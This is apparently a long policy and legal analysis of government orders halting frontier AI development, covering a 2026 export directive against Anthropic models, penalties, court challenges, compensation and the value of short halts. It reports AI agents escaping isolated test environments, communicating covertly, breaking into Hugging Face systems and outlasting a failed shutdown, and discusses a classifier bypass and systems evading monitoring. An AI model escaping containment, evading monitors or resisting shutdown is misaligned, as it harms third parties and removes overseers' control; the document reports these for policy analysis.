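The episode supports two of the five premises well. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic obeyed even though it disputed the facts and thought the process unfair. The order ended before a judge could act, so we still don't know whether the courts would have been slow enough for it to buy useful time.

The length of the halt depended on negotiation, and an order to halt AI development might not follow the same pattern. Both sides wanted a quick settlement. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Rozenshtein thought that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Anthropic could also offer to repair a filter within a couple of weeks. If officials believed that an intelligence explosion had begun, they would be much less willing to settle, and the developer might have no repair to offer,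 so a lawsuit would be more likely.

#### What the time was for

At least one official saw the order as a way to buy time. On the day of the letter, the official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within "the next few weeks" (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). No public account shows that agencies used those weeks to strengthen their security.

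The clearest product of the halt was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating bypasses like Amazon's. Officials had no agreed scale of this kind on 12 June. Anthropic proposed basing the score on how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it.

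Anthropic could have done all of this with its models running. The administration complained that the company had shown no sign of doing so, and one source told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. So the order may have helped more by pressuring Anthropic than by giving anyone extra time.

The halt also hindered people trying to make AI safer. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was testing them. American organisations that defend critical infrastructure lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems, just when the government wanted better defences. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce corrected part of this on 26 June, and Perez notes that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit reopening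 in stages as evidence comes in. But officials could have exempted testers and repair staff on the first day, and future halt orders should probably exempt them from the start.

#### What did not stop

The directive stopped almost no AI development, because it placed no limit on training. Anthropic's American employees could legally keep using both models and working on the next ones. The directive barred its foreign employees from using Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days. This may have slowed some research, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. The episode is better evidence about halting a public release than about halting development, because outsiders can check whether a release has stopped.

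No one has shown that the order prevented a catastrophe. Three days after the letter, an administration official told Axios that "the immediate crisis was averted", but the government has published no evidence of an attack that the bypass would have made possible. The lack of a disaster while the models were off proves little, since there was also none in the three days when Fable 5 was available without the new classifier. That classifier, a stricter filter, was the main change when Fable 5 came back, and Anthropic says it blocks something that weaker models could already do.

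## Why would a developer obey an order it could challenge?

On the first day of a halt, the developer can either switch its systems off and sue, or keep them running and argue, if the government prosecutes, that the order was never valid. Keeping them running would protect the company's lead, but few companies are likely to do it, because the people who decide to could go to prison if their lawyers are wrong.

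### The penalties for guessing wrong

Breaking a void order may not be an offence, since a company on trial can argue that the government had no power to issue it. But the developer has to decide whether to obey before any court has ruled. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, which one court struck down and another upheld, shows how hard it is to predict what a court will decide.

The export-control statute has some of the heaviest penalties. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also impose civil fines without a criminal trial, up to $300,000 per violation (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the department counted each of 1,000 foreign customers as a separate violation, the fines could reach $300 million.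 But the department must first offer the company a hearing, so the fines would probably come long after a 30-day halt had ended.

The criminal penalties under IEEPA, the sanctions law, are the same. The Code of Federal Regulations put the maximum civil fine in early 2026 at $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction. In 2024 Congress gave the government ten years to bring a case, so executives who defied one president's order could face charges under another president.

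Title I of the Defense Production Act has much milder penalties, at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison for a wilful violation. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term might still worry its chief executive. The government can also ask a judge to order compliance with the act. If the judge did so, a developer that kept working would be in contempt of court, and it generally couldn't defend itself by showing that the halt was illegal.

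### Suing before breaking the order

A company can get a court ruling on an order without breaking it. The best-known authority for this is *Ex parte Young* (1908), a case about railway rates in Minnesota. The state had cut the rates through three measures, and anyone who charged passengers more than the new maximum fare risked five years in prison. The railways obeyed the first two measures. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, their shareholders said that the directors had refused to resist only because the penalties were so severe.

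The shareholders sued on 31 May 1907, the day before the third measure was due to start. A federal court forbade Minnesota's attorney general, Edward Young, to enforce it, and held him in contempt when he disobeyed. The Supreme Court sided with the lower court, holding that a judge can stop an official from enforcing an unconstitutional law before anyone has violated it. The case concerned a state official, but the steel companies brought the same kind of suit against Truman's commerce secretary in 1952.

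The Court also held that a state cannot set penalties so high that they deter a company from going to court. It limited this to cases where, as with the railways, the state had given the company no hearing and the law's validity depended on complicated facts. A developer could argue that a halt based on a secret technical finding of danger meets both conditions.

Filing a lawsuit does not suspend the order, however. The penalties apply until a judge blocks it, so the company's loss from obeying is whatever it gives up before the first ruling. A developer that expects a restraining order within two days would be risking prison for two days of work if it defied the halt, while one that expects to wait a month has much more to gain by cheating. A defender of the halt therefore cannot assume both that courts will be slow and that developers will fully obey.

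The Minnesota case also gives the developer a reason to sue quickly. At that stage, the federal court blocked only the third measure, because the railways had already put the other two into operation. A judge might likewise see little urgency in blocking an order that a developer had quietly obeyed for several weeks.

### Suppliers, customers and investors

Even a developer that wanted to defy the order might not be able to. Frontier developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and the export statute punishes anyone who aids or permits a violation. A cloud company would face the same criminal penalties as the developer but would have much less to gain from defying the order, and it could suspend the developer's account within minutes. The government could also send the order directly to the cloud company. The developer would then have to persuade a judge to protect its supplier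 as well as itself.

Not every supplier would give in at once. Some cloud companies have invested heavily in the developers they serve, as Amazon has in Anthropic, and would lose both revenue and the value of their investment. A developer with its own data centres would also be less exposed to pressure from suppliers. Chipmakers have little influence over a 30-day halt, because withholding new chips doesn't stop the ones already running.

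Officials can use government contracts to punish a company without prosecuting it. Anthropic lost federal customers because of its dispute with the Pentagon even though it had not broken any order, so a developer that openly defied one could expect worse.

Investors might push a developer to obey or to resist. They would not want its executives indicted, but they would also lose if a rival got ahead. In Minnesota, the railways' shareholders wanted the companies to stop obeying. A developer's shareholders would probably press it to sue rather than ignore the order.

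### When a request is enough

In June 2026 the US government held back an OpenAI model without issuing an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

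OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer.

OpenAI did not think the model was too dangerous to release. In its tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI said that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, but that complying was the surest way to a wide release.

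The Commerce Department cleared that release less than two weeks later (Stan, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, 2026). GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. Chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. A source told Axios that the company had begun working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its two models. Still, OpenAI made its decision within two weeks of that withdrawal, when it had good reason to think that refusing could bring an order. It also knew that it would want to release more models and that the same officials would be looking at them. It is hard to say how much of its agreement came from goodwill and how much from fear.

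A request gives a judge almost nothing to block, which is a great advantage for a president who wants time. But the company decides how much to give up. OpenAI delayed wide release by 13 days, while its partners used the model and its staff kept testing it. That is poor evidence that a developer would stop training or internal research if asked.

The White House has since made this kind of review more regular, but not more open. Executive Order 14409, the June order on frontier AI, told agencies to design a voluntary process for developers to give the government early access to powerful models. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) discussed a draft of the order in May. They accepted that a voluntary programme could become a template for a compulsory one, but they worried more that, without a settled process, officials would improvise and overreach in a crisis.

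The White House says it finished the framework on 1 August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the White House has described the framework only in general terms and has not disclosed which companies take part or its legal basis. Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, requested the records in August and sued for them on 1 September. Allen argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. That may be right, but it is hard to judge while the terms are secret. A company that felt coerced would also have trouble challenging a process that is officially voluntary.

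### Obeying only in part

A developer that would never openly defy a halt might still interpret it narrowly. The heaviest penalties apply only to wilful violations, so a company that has written advice from its lawyers and reads an unclear order in its own favour takes a much smaller risk than one that ignores a clear order.

Suppose the president bans "the development of frontier AI models" for 30 days. The company stops training but uses its existing model to write research code and design experiments, arguing that this is research, not development. Officials could close that gap by banning all internal use of the model, but that would also stop the safety tests the halt was meant to allow, unless they wrote an exception. The company could then dispute what counts as a safety test.

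A limit on the size of training runs would be clearer but easier to get around. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. If a halt banned only runs above that size, a developer could still carry out ten runs of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations each, for a total of nine times the threshold. These runs might not produce a new frontier model, but the developer could learn from them how to train one.

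A halt also delays a developer's next large run less if the developer can keep preparing for it in the meantime. If it needs another 20 days to prepare, a 28-day halt delays the run by only eight days.

A developer could move some work abroad. The U.S. Congress limited the Defense Production Act to the United States and its territories, so a developer that already rents computers in another country might claim that the order does not cover them. The government would answer that the staff running those computers are still in California. Copying the model's weights to a foreign data centre could also break export rules, if those rules cover the weights, and the export statute makes any act intended to evade it an offence. In any case, a company could not move most of its computing overseas in a month.

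Secret violations seem less likely than these disputes. Large training runs leave traces in electricity use and cloud bills, and many employees would know about them. Under the export statute, the Commerce Department can inspect records and subpoena witnesses, and lying to investigators is a separate offence. These powers are less useful against a company that openly says it has complied but defines compliance differently than the government does.

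### What could the developer recover if it won?

A developer that wins in court can restart its systems, but it probably gets no money for the time it lost. The Administrative Procedure Act does not provide for damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows many suits over harm done by federal employees, excludes both officials' policy decisions and anything employees do with due care under a statute or regulation, even an invalid one. Presidents are immune from damages suits over their official acts, and the Supreme Court has made it very hard to sue other federal officials personally for violating the Constitution.

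The best remaining option is the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the county had stopped a church from rebuilding its campground after a flood. The Supreme Court held that if a regulation takes away all use of a property, the government owes compensation for the period the regulation was in force, even if the government later drops it.

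*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) makes it harder for a developer to win a claim that a temporary halt is a taking of its property. Landowners near Lake Tahoe had been unable to build for 32 months, and the Supreme Court refused to treat the delay as an automatic taking. Courts instead weigh the economic harm, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the nature of the government's action. A 30-day halt would look short next to that delay, although a month is worth far more to a frontier developer than to the owner of an empty plot.

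An unlawful order creates another obstacle to compensation, because the government owes compensation only for takings that it authorised. After the Supreme Court ended the CDC's eviction ban, landlords claimed compensation, and the government, which had defended the ban as lawful, argued that the CDC had never had the authority to impose it. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected that argument in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), holding that an unlawful act can still count as authorised if officials acted in good faith within their normal duties and Congress had not expressly forbidden it.

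*Darby* would be of limited help to a developer. The landlords in that case said the ban had forced them to house people they wanted to remove. Courts treat that as a physical taking and judge it by a stricter rule. A company that can't use its own computers would normally have to rely instead on the balancing test from *Tahoe-Sierra*.

The good-faith condition could also make the most clearly unlawful order the cheapest for the government. A developer might have a claim for compensation if the halt order was arguably lawful, but might have none if officials knew that no honest reading of the statute supported it. The claim could also fail if Congress had already refused to create the power. The Federal Circuit distinguished *Darby* from an older case in which Congress had twice rejected the expansion of a military base.

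Under a provision of the Defense Production Act that the U.S. Congress passed in 1950, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result from complying with an order under the act, even if a court later holds the order invalid. This provision does not expire with the act's main powers. It would help a developer whose customers sued over lost access, or a cloud company whose developer sued over a suspended account. This removes one reason to resist an order, although the provision does not compensate the company for its own losses.

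The June 2026 directive rested on export law, not this act. Even so, Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over it, blamed the government rather than Anthropic. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion said in its complaint that Anthropic had acted "under threat of enforcement consequences".

Importers can claim refunds of illegal tariffs, but a developer that cannot recover its losses from a halt pays for a precaution meant to protect everyone. That seems fair if its system was about to escape control, and much less fair if the officials were mistaken.

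The lack of a clear right to compensation also makes the halt easier to block. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the steel seizure case, the government argued that the companies did not need an injunction because they could claim compensation later. The U.S. Supreme Court doubted that anyone could recover money for an unlawful seizure, and thought the damage to a working business would be hard to measure. In a 1912 patent case, by contrast, the Court had refused to let a patent owner seek an injunction against a federal officer, because Congress had by then given such owners a right to compensation.

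Government lawyers defending a halt would therefore want to tell the first judge that the developer can be compensated later, but might want to tell a later judge that it can't. If Congress promised compensation in advance, the halt would be fairer and the developer would find it harder to show irreparable harm. But money could not restore the developer's lead, so even a generous promise might not keep the halt in force.

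## What are a few weeks of halted development worth?

A few weeks can be enough to repair a known fault or secure a dangerous system, but probably not to negotiate a treaty. Their value also depends on how fast AI research is moving when the halt begins and on whether rivals stop too.

### How much time should a president expect?

The time bought runs from when the developer finishes complying until the order stops binding it. A president can't know when a court will act, and so has to work with odds. In this example, the odds are invented, the order has no expiry date, and the developer needs two days to shut its systems down.

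| What happens | Chance | Order stops binding | Time bought | Chance × time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge quickly grants a restraining order | 30% | Day 5 | 3 days | 0.9 |
| A judge grants an injunction after a fuller hearing | 50% | Day 27 | 25 days | 12.5 |
| Stays keep the order alive for months | 20% | Day 120 | 118 days | 23.6 |
| **Mean** | | | | **37 days** |

The mean is 37 days, but none of the three outcomes is close to that. The most likely outcome is 25 days, and there is an 80% chance of getting 25 or fewer. The long case has only a 20% chance but accounts for nearly two-thirds of the mean.

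Small changes to the long case therefore move the mean a lot. If the long case has a 10% chance and a quick block has a 40% chance, the mean drops to about 26 days. A 30-day expiry date would shorten the long case to 28 days and lower the mean to 19 days. Officials might accept that loss, because a fixed end date can make a judge more patient, as it did with the eviction ban.

Officials should plan for the halt to last 25 days but be ready for it to end after three. In four cases out of five, it would end before a 37-day job was finished. The most urgent work, such as copying the system's logs and securing its weights, should happen in the first three days.

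### Why faster research makes the time more valuable

A 25-day halt postpones 25 days' worth of change if AI research is running at its ordinary speed, and 250 days' worth if AI systems have made research ten times faster.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, 25 days of ordinary progress would reduce the computing power needed by between 7% and 24%, while 250 days' worth would divide it by between 2 and 17.

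A complete 25-day halt delays every later development by 25 calendar days, not 250, however fast research was going. Once the developer restarts, it can complete the postponed 250 days' worth of change in the next 25 days.

A halt is more valuable when research is faster, because outsiders can then do little without one. Suppose safety testers need 25 days to examine a system. At ordinary speed, their results are 25 days out of date when they finish, which is tolerable. At ten times that speed, the developer makes 250 days' worth of progress in the same period, and the results may describe a system that nobody uses any more. A halt lets the testers finish while their results still apply.

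#### If progress feeds on itself

Research may also keep getting faster. Models of a software-driven intelligence explosion typically hold the number of chips fixed and assume that AI systems do the research. In these models, progress accelerates if each improvement speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder to find.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first doubling of AI ability takes 100 days and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The second takes 80 days and the tenth takes about 13. In theory, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 500 days. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the last, progress slows and there is no explosion.

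In the explosive case, a 25-day halt at the start delays a quarter of a doubling, while a 25-day halt just before the tenth doubling delays two doublings. The later halt delays more, but it comes after nine doublings, when the company's system may be too capable for anyone to contain.

Real research would hit limits that this arithmetic leaves out, because experiments need chips and some experiments take a fixed amount of time. One of the main disagreements about whether an explosion is possible at all is over how soon those limits would matter.

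### How fast is AI research now?

The evidence fits a speed-up of about two times much better than one of ten. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

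At twice the earlier pace, a 25-day halt would delay about 50 days' worth of progress. Across METR's full range, the figure is 33 to 75 days.

METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop research from speeding up further, which bears directly on whether an explosion is possible. But outsiders can't check this properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

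The speed-up probably varies across different parts of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the company's own research, describes the agents' performance as uneven. A company could get a lot faster at writing code and running experiments while its AI still produced few good ideas.

The evidence could become outdated quickly. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. But METR studied only Anthropic, and other companies may not follow the same trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure. A president might therefore have to decide on a halt without knowing whether research is running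 at two or five times its old speed.

### What OpenAI did with two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, and the two pauses are the best evidence of what a short halt can achieve.

The first followed a break-in. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. Perez recounts that the agents found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and that 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

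OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. It also began isolating risky programs more strictly and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI now expects them to pause the work.

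OpenAI did not finish the work in two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it had not yet moved a significant number of other jobs to more secure systems. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune (2026) also pointed to a weakness in monitoring a model's written reasoning, since other research has found that this reasoning does not always reveal the model's real goals.

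On 20 September, about a month later, an agent got out again. It was working on a search task when it used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today). The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. The model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

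OpenAI's second pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. However, an Associated Press story on KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, puts the decision on 25 September, which would make the pause six days long rather than eleven.

OpenAI made several changes during or soon after this pause:

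- It abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped, and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model from straying.
- On 28 September it published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue.
- It cut frontier training off from the live internet and gave its models saved copies and simulations of websites instead.
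- It set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and messages between isolated tasks among their findings.
- It built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a command.

Cutting off the internet is the most striking of these changes, because employees of frontier labs had insisted it was nearly infeasible. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models…* (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who doubted that the safety benefits would justify the burden on a company acting alone. OpenAI announced the change on 23 October.

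That was three weeks after the pause ended, so it is unclear how much of the new system was ready by 1 October. The second escape shows that at least one serious gap remained after the first pause. Still, OpenAI achieved more in these weeks than a sceptic might have expected. It replaced a shutdown that had failed with one that works in seconds, which is a real improvement.

A government would find it harder to get the same results from an unwilling company. OpenAI chose what to stop and kept its public products running, and the engineers who repaired the system already understood it. A developer suing over a halt order has reason to tell officials as little as possible.

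Both pauses were voluntary. An order is necessary only if the developer refuses to stop, hasn't noticed the danger, or would stop for less time than the repair takes.

### Work that depends on outsiders

Some useful work needs little more than the developer's cooperation. Anthropic trained its new filter during the 18-day June directive, and government researchers had time to test it. A 25-day halt would be well suited to fixing a similar fault in another model.

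Securing a model's weights is urgent and hard to finish. Barnett notes that the weights of the best openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A company can restrict access to the weights within hours and look for signs of copying within days. But it can't prove to another government that no copies exist, even if it has deleted them all.

International talks would take much longer. Barnett's plan for lasting restraint would have states gather AI chips in monitored data centres, track the production of new ones and check each other's compliance. That would take more than a month to set up, but a month might be enough for a narrower deal, such as a matching pause or an exchange of evidence about a dangerous system. A government that had already stopped its own companies would be in a better position to ask for such a deal.

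Even companies that agree in principle have been slow to settle the details. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs and coordinating checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to Perez. Eleven weeks later, at the end of November, OpenAI proposed a further plan for shared limits but left the exact threshold open, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains.

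Congress can act quickly in a crisis. In 1933 it ratified the bank holiday in three days. It has moved more slowly on AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, had not passed by early October.

Congress could ratify a halt within 25 days, but deciding when to lift it would be harder. Officials deciding which banks to reopen in 1933 had ways to separate sound banks from unsound ones. There is no accepted test of that kind for a frontier AI system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Officials who ordered a halt without first deciding what would count as safe could spend most of it arguing about that.

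### Rivals who keep working

If the government halts only one company, it delays the most advanced AI by at most that company's lead over its nearest rival. Suppose the leader is 10 days ahead and the government halts it for 25. The rival catches up on day 10, so the remaining 15 days don't delay the frontier any further. Those days can still be useful if the danger comes from a fault in the halted company's system that its rivals' systems don't share.

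An order covering every American frontier developer would close most of this gap at home. OpenAI's experience suggests that many developers would prefer it to stopping alone. The company says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival labs, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought an agreement might be difficult. Anthropic was already slowing some of its work. After escapes in its own tests, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training in some settings, according to 北京商报.

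Developers abroad could continue. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so a single 25-day halt would narrow the American lead without erasing it, though a series of halts could erase it. Barnett argues that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, and that almost any lasting restraint therefore needs international verification.

An American company might lose less ground from a halt during an intelligence explosion, at least if it is the only company to have reached that stage. Suppose its research runs ten times faster than a foreign rival's. During a 25-day halt, the rival makes 25 ordinary days of progress, which the American company can match in two and a half days after it restarts. But if the rival is about to reach the same stage, those 25 days could decide who gets there first. American officials would probably not know whether the rival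 was that close.

The halt might also slow foreign rivals that rely on distillation, which means training their models on the answers of American ones. They would lose access to those answers if the halt covered public use of the American models, but not if it covered only internal research.

### The rush when the order ends

A developer can make up some of the lost time after a halt. Its researchers can still read and plan while the machines are off, so they may have a long list of experiments ready when work resumes. If that backlog lets the developer work 25% faster than before, it makes up a 25-day delay in 100 days. The speedup depends largely on the developer's chips, because it can't recover the computing time lost while they were idle.

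The rush could leave the public less safe than if there had been no halt. A company that has lost a month to its rivals will be tempted to save time on testing, which the halt was supposed to strengthen. It may also want to finish a large training run before the government can issue another order. Officials could reduce this risk by letting work resume in stages, but they may have no power to require this after a court has blocked the order.

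### Acting too early or too late

Perez uses an escalator's stop button to show two opposite ways a stop can fail. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button for no reason can injure people too, because the sudden stop may throw riders off balance.

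Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. This suggests that people often fail to stop harmful systems. The sample can't show how often people stop safe ones, because it includes only cases where harm occurred.

A false alarm is especially harmful when the order is legally doubtful, because once a court has struck down the first order, a second may last only a day or two. OpenAI said in September that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. Unlike a president whose order has already lost in court, a company can repeat a voluntary pause as often as it likes.

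AI development continues while officials wait for clear evidence. If research is running at ten times its ordinary speed, a week spent deciding allows 70 days' worth of progress at the ordinary speed, and the two days the developer needs to shut down allow another 20.

Timing also matters because it is much easier to stop someone training a dangerous model than to stop people using one that already exists. Barnett says training may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a single small cluster can run the finished model. A halt that begins the day before a dangerous training run ends could be worth far more than one that begins the day after. Barnett thinks governments may not know when they have passed the point of no return, and so recommends acting early.

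That is good advice for laws and monitoring systems, which Congress can set up in advance and use repeatedly. It fits a one-off emergency order less well, because acting early makes a false alarm more likely. The argument for buying time is stronger if officials have evidence about a particular system than if they are worried about AI's general direction.

### When a short halt is worth most

Suppose a developer's own tests show that its newest system can evade the monitoring on its servers. The weights have not left the company, and its engineers think they can close the gap in two weeks. Its managers want to keep the system running because a rival is close behind, but the same order covers the rival. A 25-day halt could let the engineers fix the fault before the system escapes and nobody can recall it. The halt would be valuable even at today's research speeds, and more so if the system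 were speeding up work on its successor.

The same 25 days are worth nothing if someone has already copied the weights to a server abroad, where an American order can't stop anyone from running them. They are also worth little or nothing if officials are worried about the pace of AI in general and have no particular test or repair in mind. On day 26 the developer would switch the same system back on, and officials would know little more about it than when they signed the order.

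## May officials issue an order they expect to lose in court?

Officials who expect to lose in court may still issue a halt order if they honestly believe the law allows it. If they believe the law forbids it, the order is much harder to defend. The most careful defences of breaking the law in an emergency require officials to admit they are breaking it, but a plan that relies on slow courts usually depends on not admitting it.

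### Expecting to lose and knowing the order is unlawful

A new president swears to execute the office faithfully and to "preserve, protect and defend the Constitution". The Constitution also requires the president to see that officials carry out the laws faithfully. Neither the oath nor this duty requires the president to win in court. An official can think that the Defense Production Act covers a halt and still predict that most judges will disagree.

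Suppose government lawyers give the 30-day order a one-in-four chance of surviving in court, and the commerce secretary has to decide whether to sign it. If the secretary has read the arguments and thinks the government's reading of the act is the better one, signing is an ordinary part of the job, since governments often lose cases they believed in.

The decision is harder if the secretary thinks the legal reading behind the order is probably wrong but reasonable enough to argue in court. On a strict view, the secretary should refuse, because executing the law faithfully means following one's own best reading of it. On a looser view, any reading that a lawyer can argue in good faith is enough, because courts exist to correct mistakes. Federal procedure holds lawyers to roughly the looser standard when they file a brief. A halt order seems to call for more confidence than a brief, because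 it shuts a company down before any court has ruled, while a brief only asks a court to act.

If the secretary believes that no honest reading of the act supports the order, citing it is a pretence. A useful test is whether the secretary would tell the judge what they really think about the order's legality. A sincere official would risk little by doing so, but one who is counting on delay could lose the halt. President Biden's remark about the eviction ban falls between these cases, since he saw both some chance of winning and a way to gain time.

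### The case for acting anyway

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic defence of letting rulers break the law. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1689) argued that rulers need a power to act for the public good without the law's permission, "and sometimes even against it", because legislatures can't foresee everything and may be too slow in a crisis. He called this power prerogative. His example was a ruler who pulls down an innocent man's house to stop a fire spreading from the house next door.

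The example fits a halt order quite well, because the developer may have done nothing wrong either. But anyone can see a burning house, while the evidence of an intelligence explosion might be a set of secret test results that experts read differently. Locke also provided very little protection against a ruler who makes the wrong decision. He thought that people who believe a ruler has abused prerogative have no judge on earth to turn to and can only revolt, which makes him a poor guide for a country where a judge can hear the case the next day.

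Thomas Jefferson wrote to John B. Colvin on 20 September 1810 that obeying the written law is a high duty but "not the highest". He thought that a country that lost its existence by following its laws too scrupulously would lose the laws too. He was not neutral on the question, which Colvin had asked with General James Wilkinson in mind. Wilkinson had made illegal arrests in New Orleans during Jefferson's presidency while putting down a suspected conspiracy.

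Jefferson tested his principle on a hypothetical case in which a president can buy the Floridas at a good price, but Congress has not provided the money and will not meet for three weeks. Jefferson thought that so short a wait was a strong reason to obey the law. But if an opponent in Congress could drag out the debate until the offer was gone, he thought the president should buy the land and trust the country to forgive the breach.

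A commentary published with Jefferson's *Letter to John B. Colvin* points out that he never claimed the Constitution allowed officers to act beyond the law in an emergency. In his view, they had to be open about what they had done and accept the judgment of Congress or the people. A president who followed Jefferson would therefore first have to ask whether Congress could authorize the halt in time, and then admit openly that the order went beyond the law.

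On 27 April 1861, early in the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus around Baltimore, where prisoners could then be held without a judge reviewing their detention. *Ex Parte Merryman*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, explains that he was worried about the safety of Washington. According to the court's report of *Ex parte Merryman* (1861), soldiers arrested a Maryland man, John Merryman, on 25 May. The next day Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the commander of Fort McHenry to produce him, but the commander refused.

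Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, because the clause that permits suspension is in the part of the Constitution about Congress. The army kept Merryman in prison anyway. In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted so that he could avoid breaking that one. But he added that he did not think he had broken it, since the Constitution did not specify who could suspend habeas corpus. He was more candid about his early military measures, which he said he had taken "whether strictly legal or not", trusting Congress to ratify them. Congress ratified those measures on 6 August.

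Defenders of a legally doubtful halt order usually promise that the government will obey the courts in the end, so Lincoln's example is awkward for them. His army kept holding John Merryman after the chief justice ruled against the detention. A president who relied on that case would be claiming a right to keep the AI system off even after losing in court.

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule (2009) compare the terrorist attacks of September 2001 with the financial crisis of 2008 and explain why presidents tend to get their way in emergencies. The public demands fast action, and legislators and judges, who know they lack information, hand power to the executive because they see no real alternative. Courts said little about counter-terrorism policy until 2004. Even when the Supreme Court ruled against the government in 2006 and 2008, it did not order anyone's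 release. Posner and Vermeule also think this deference is largely right. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they reject the argument that judges must be strict because frightened officials make bad policy.

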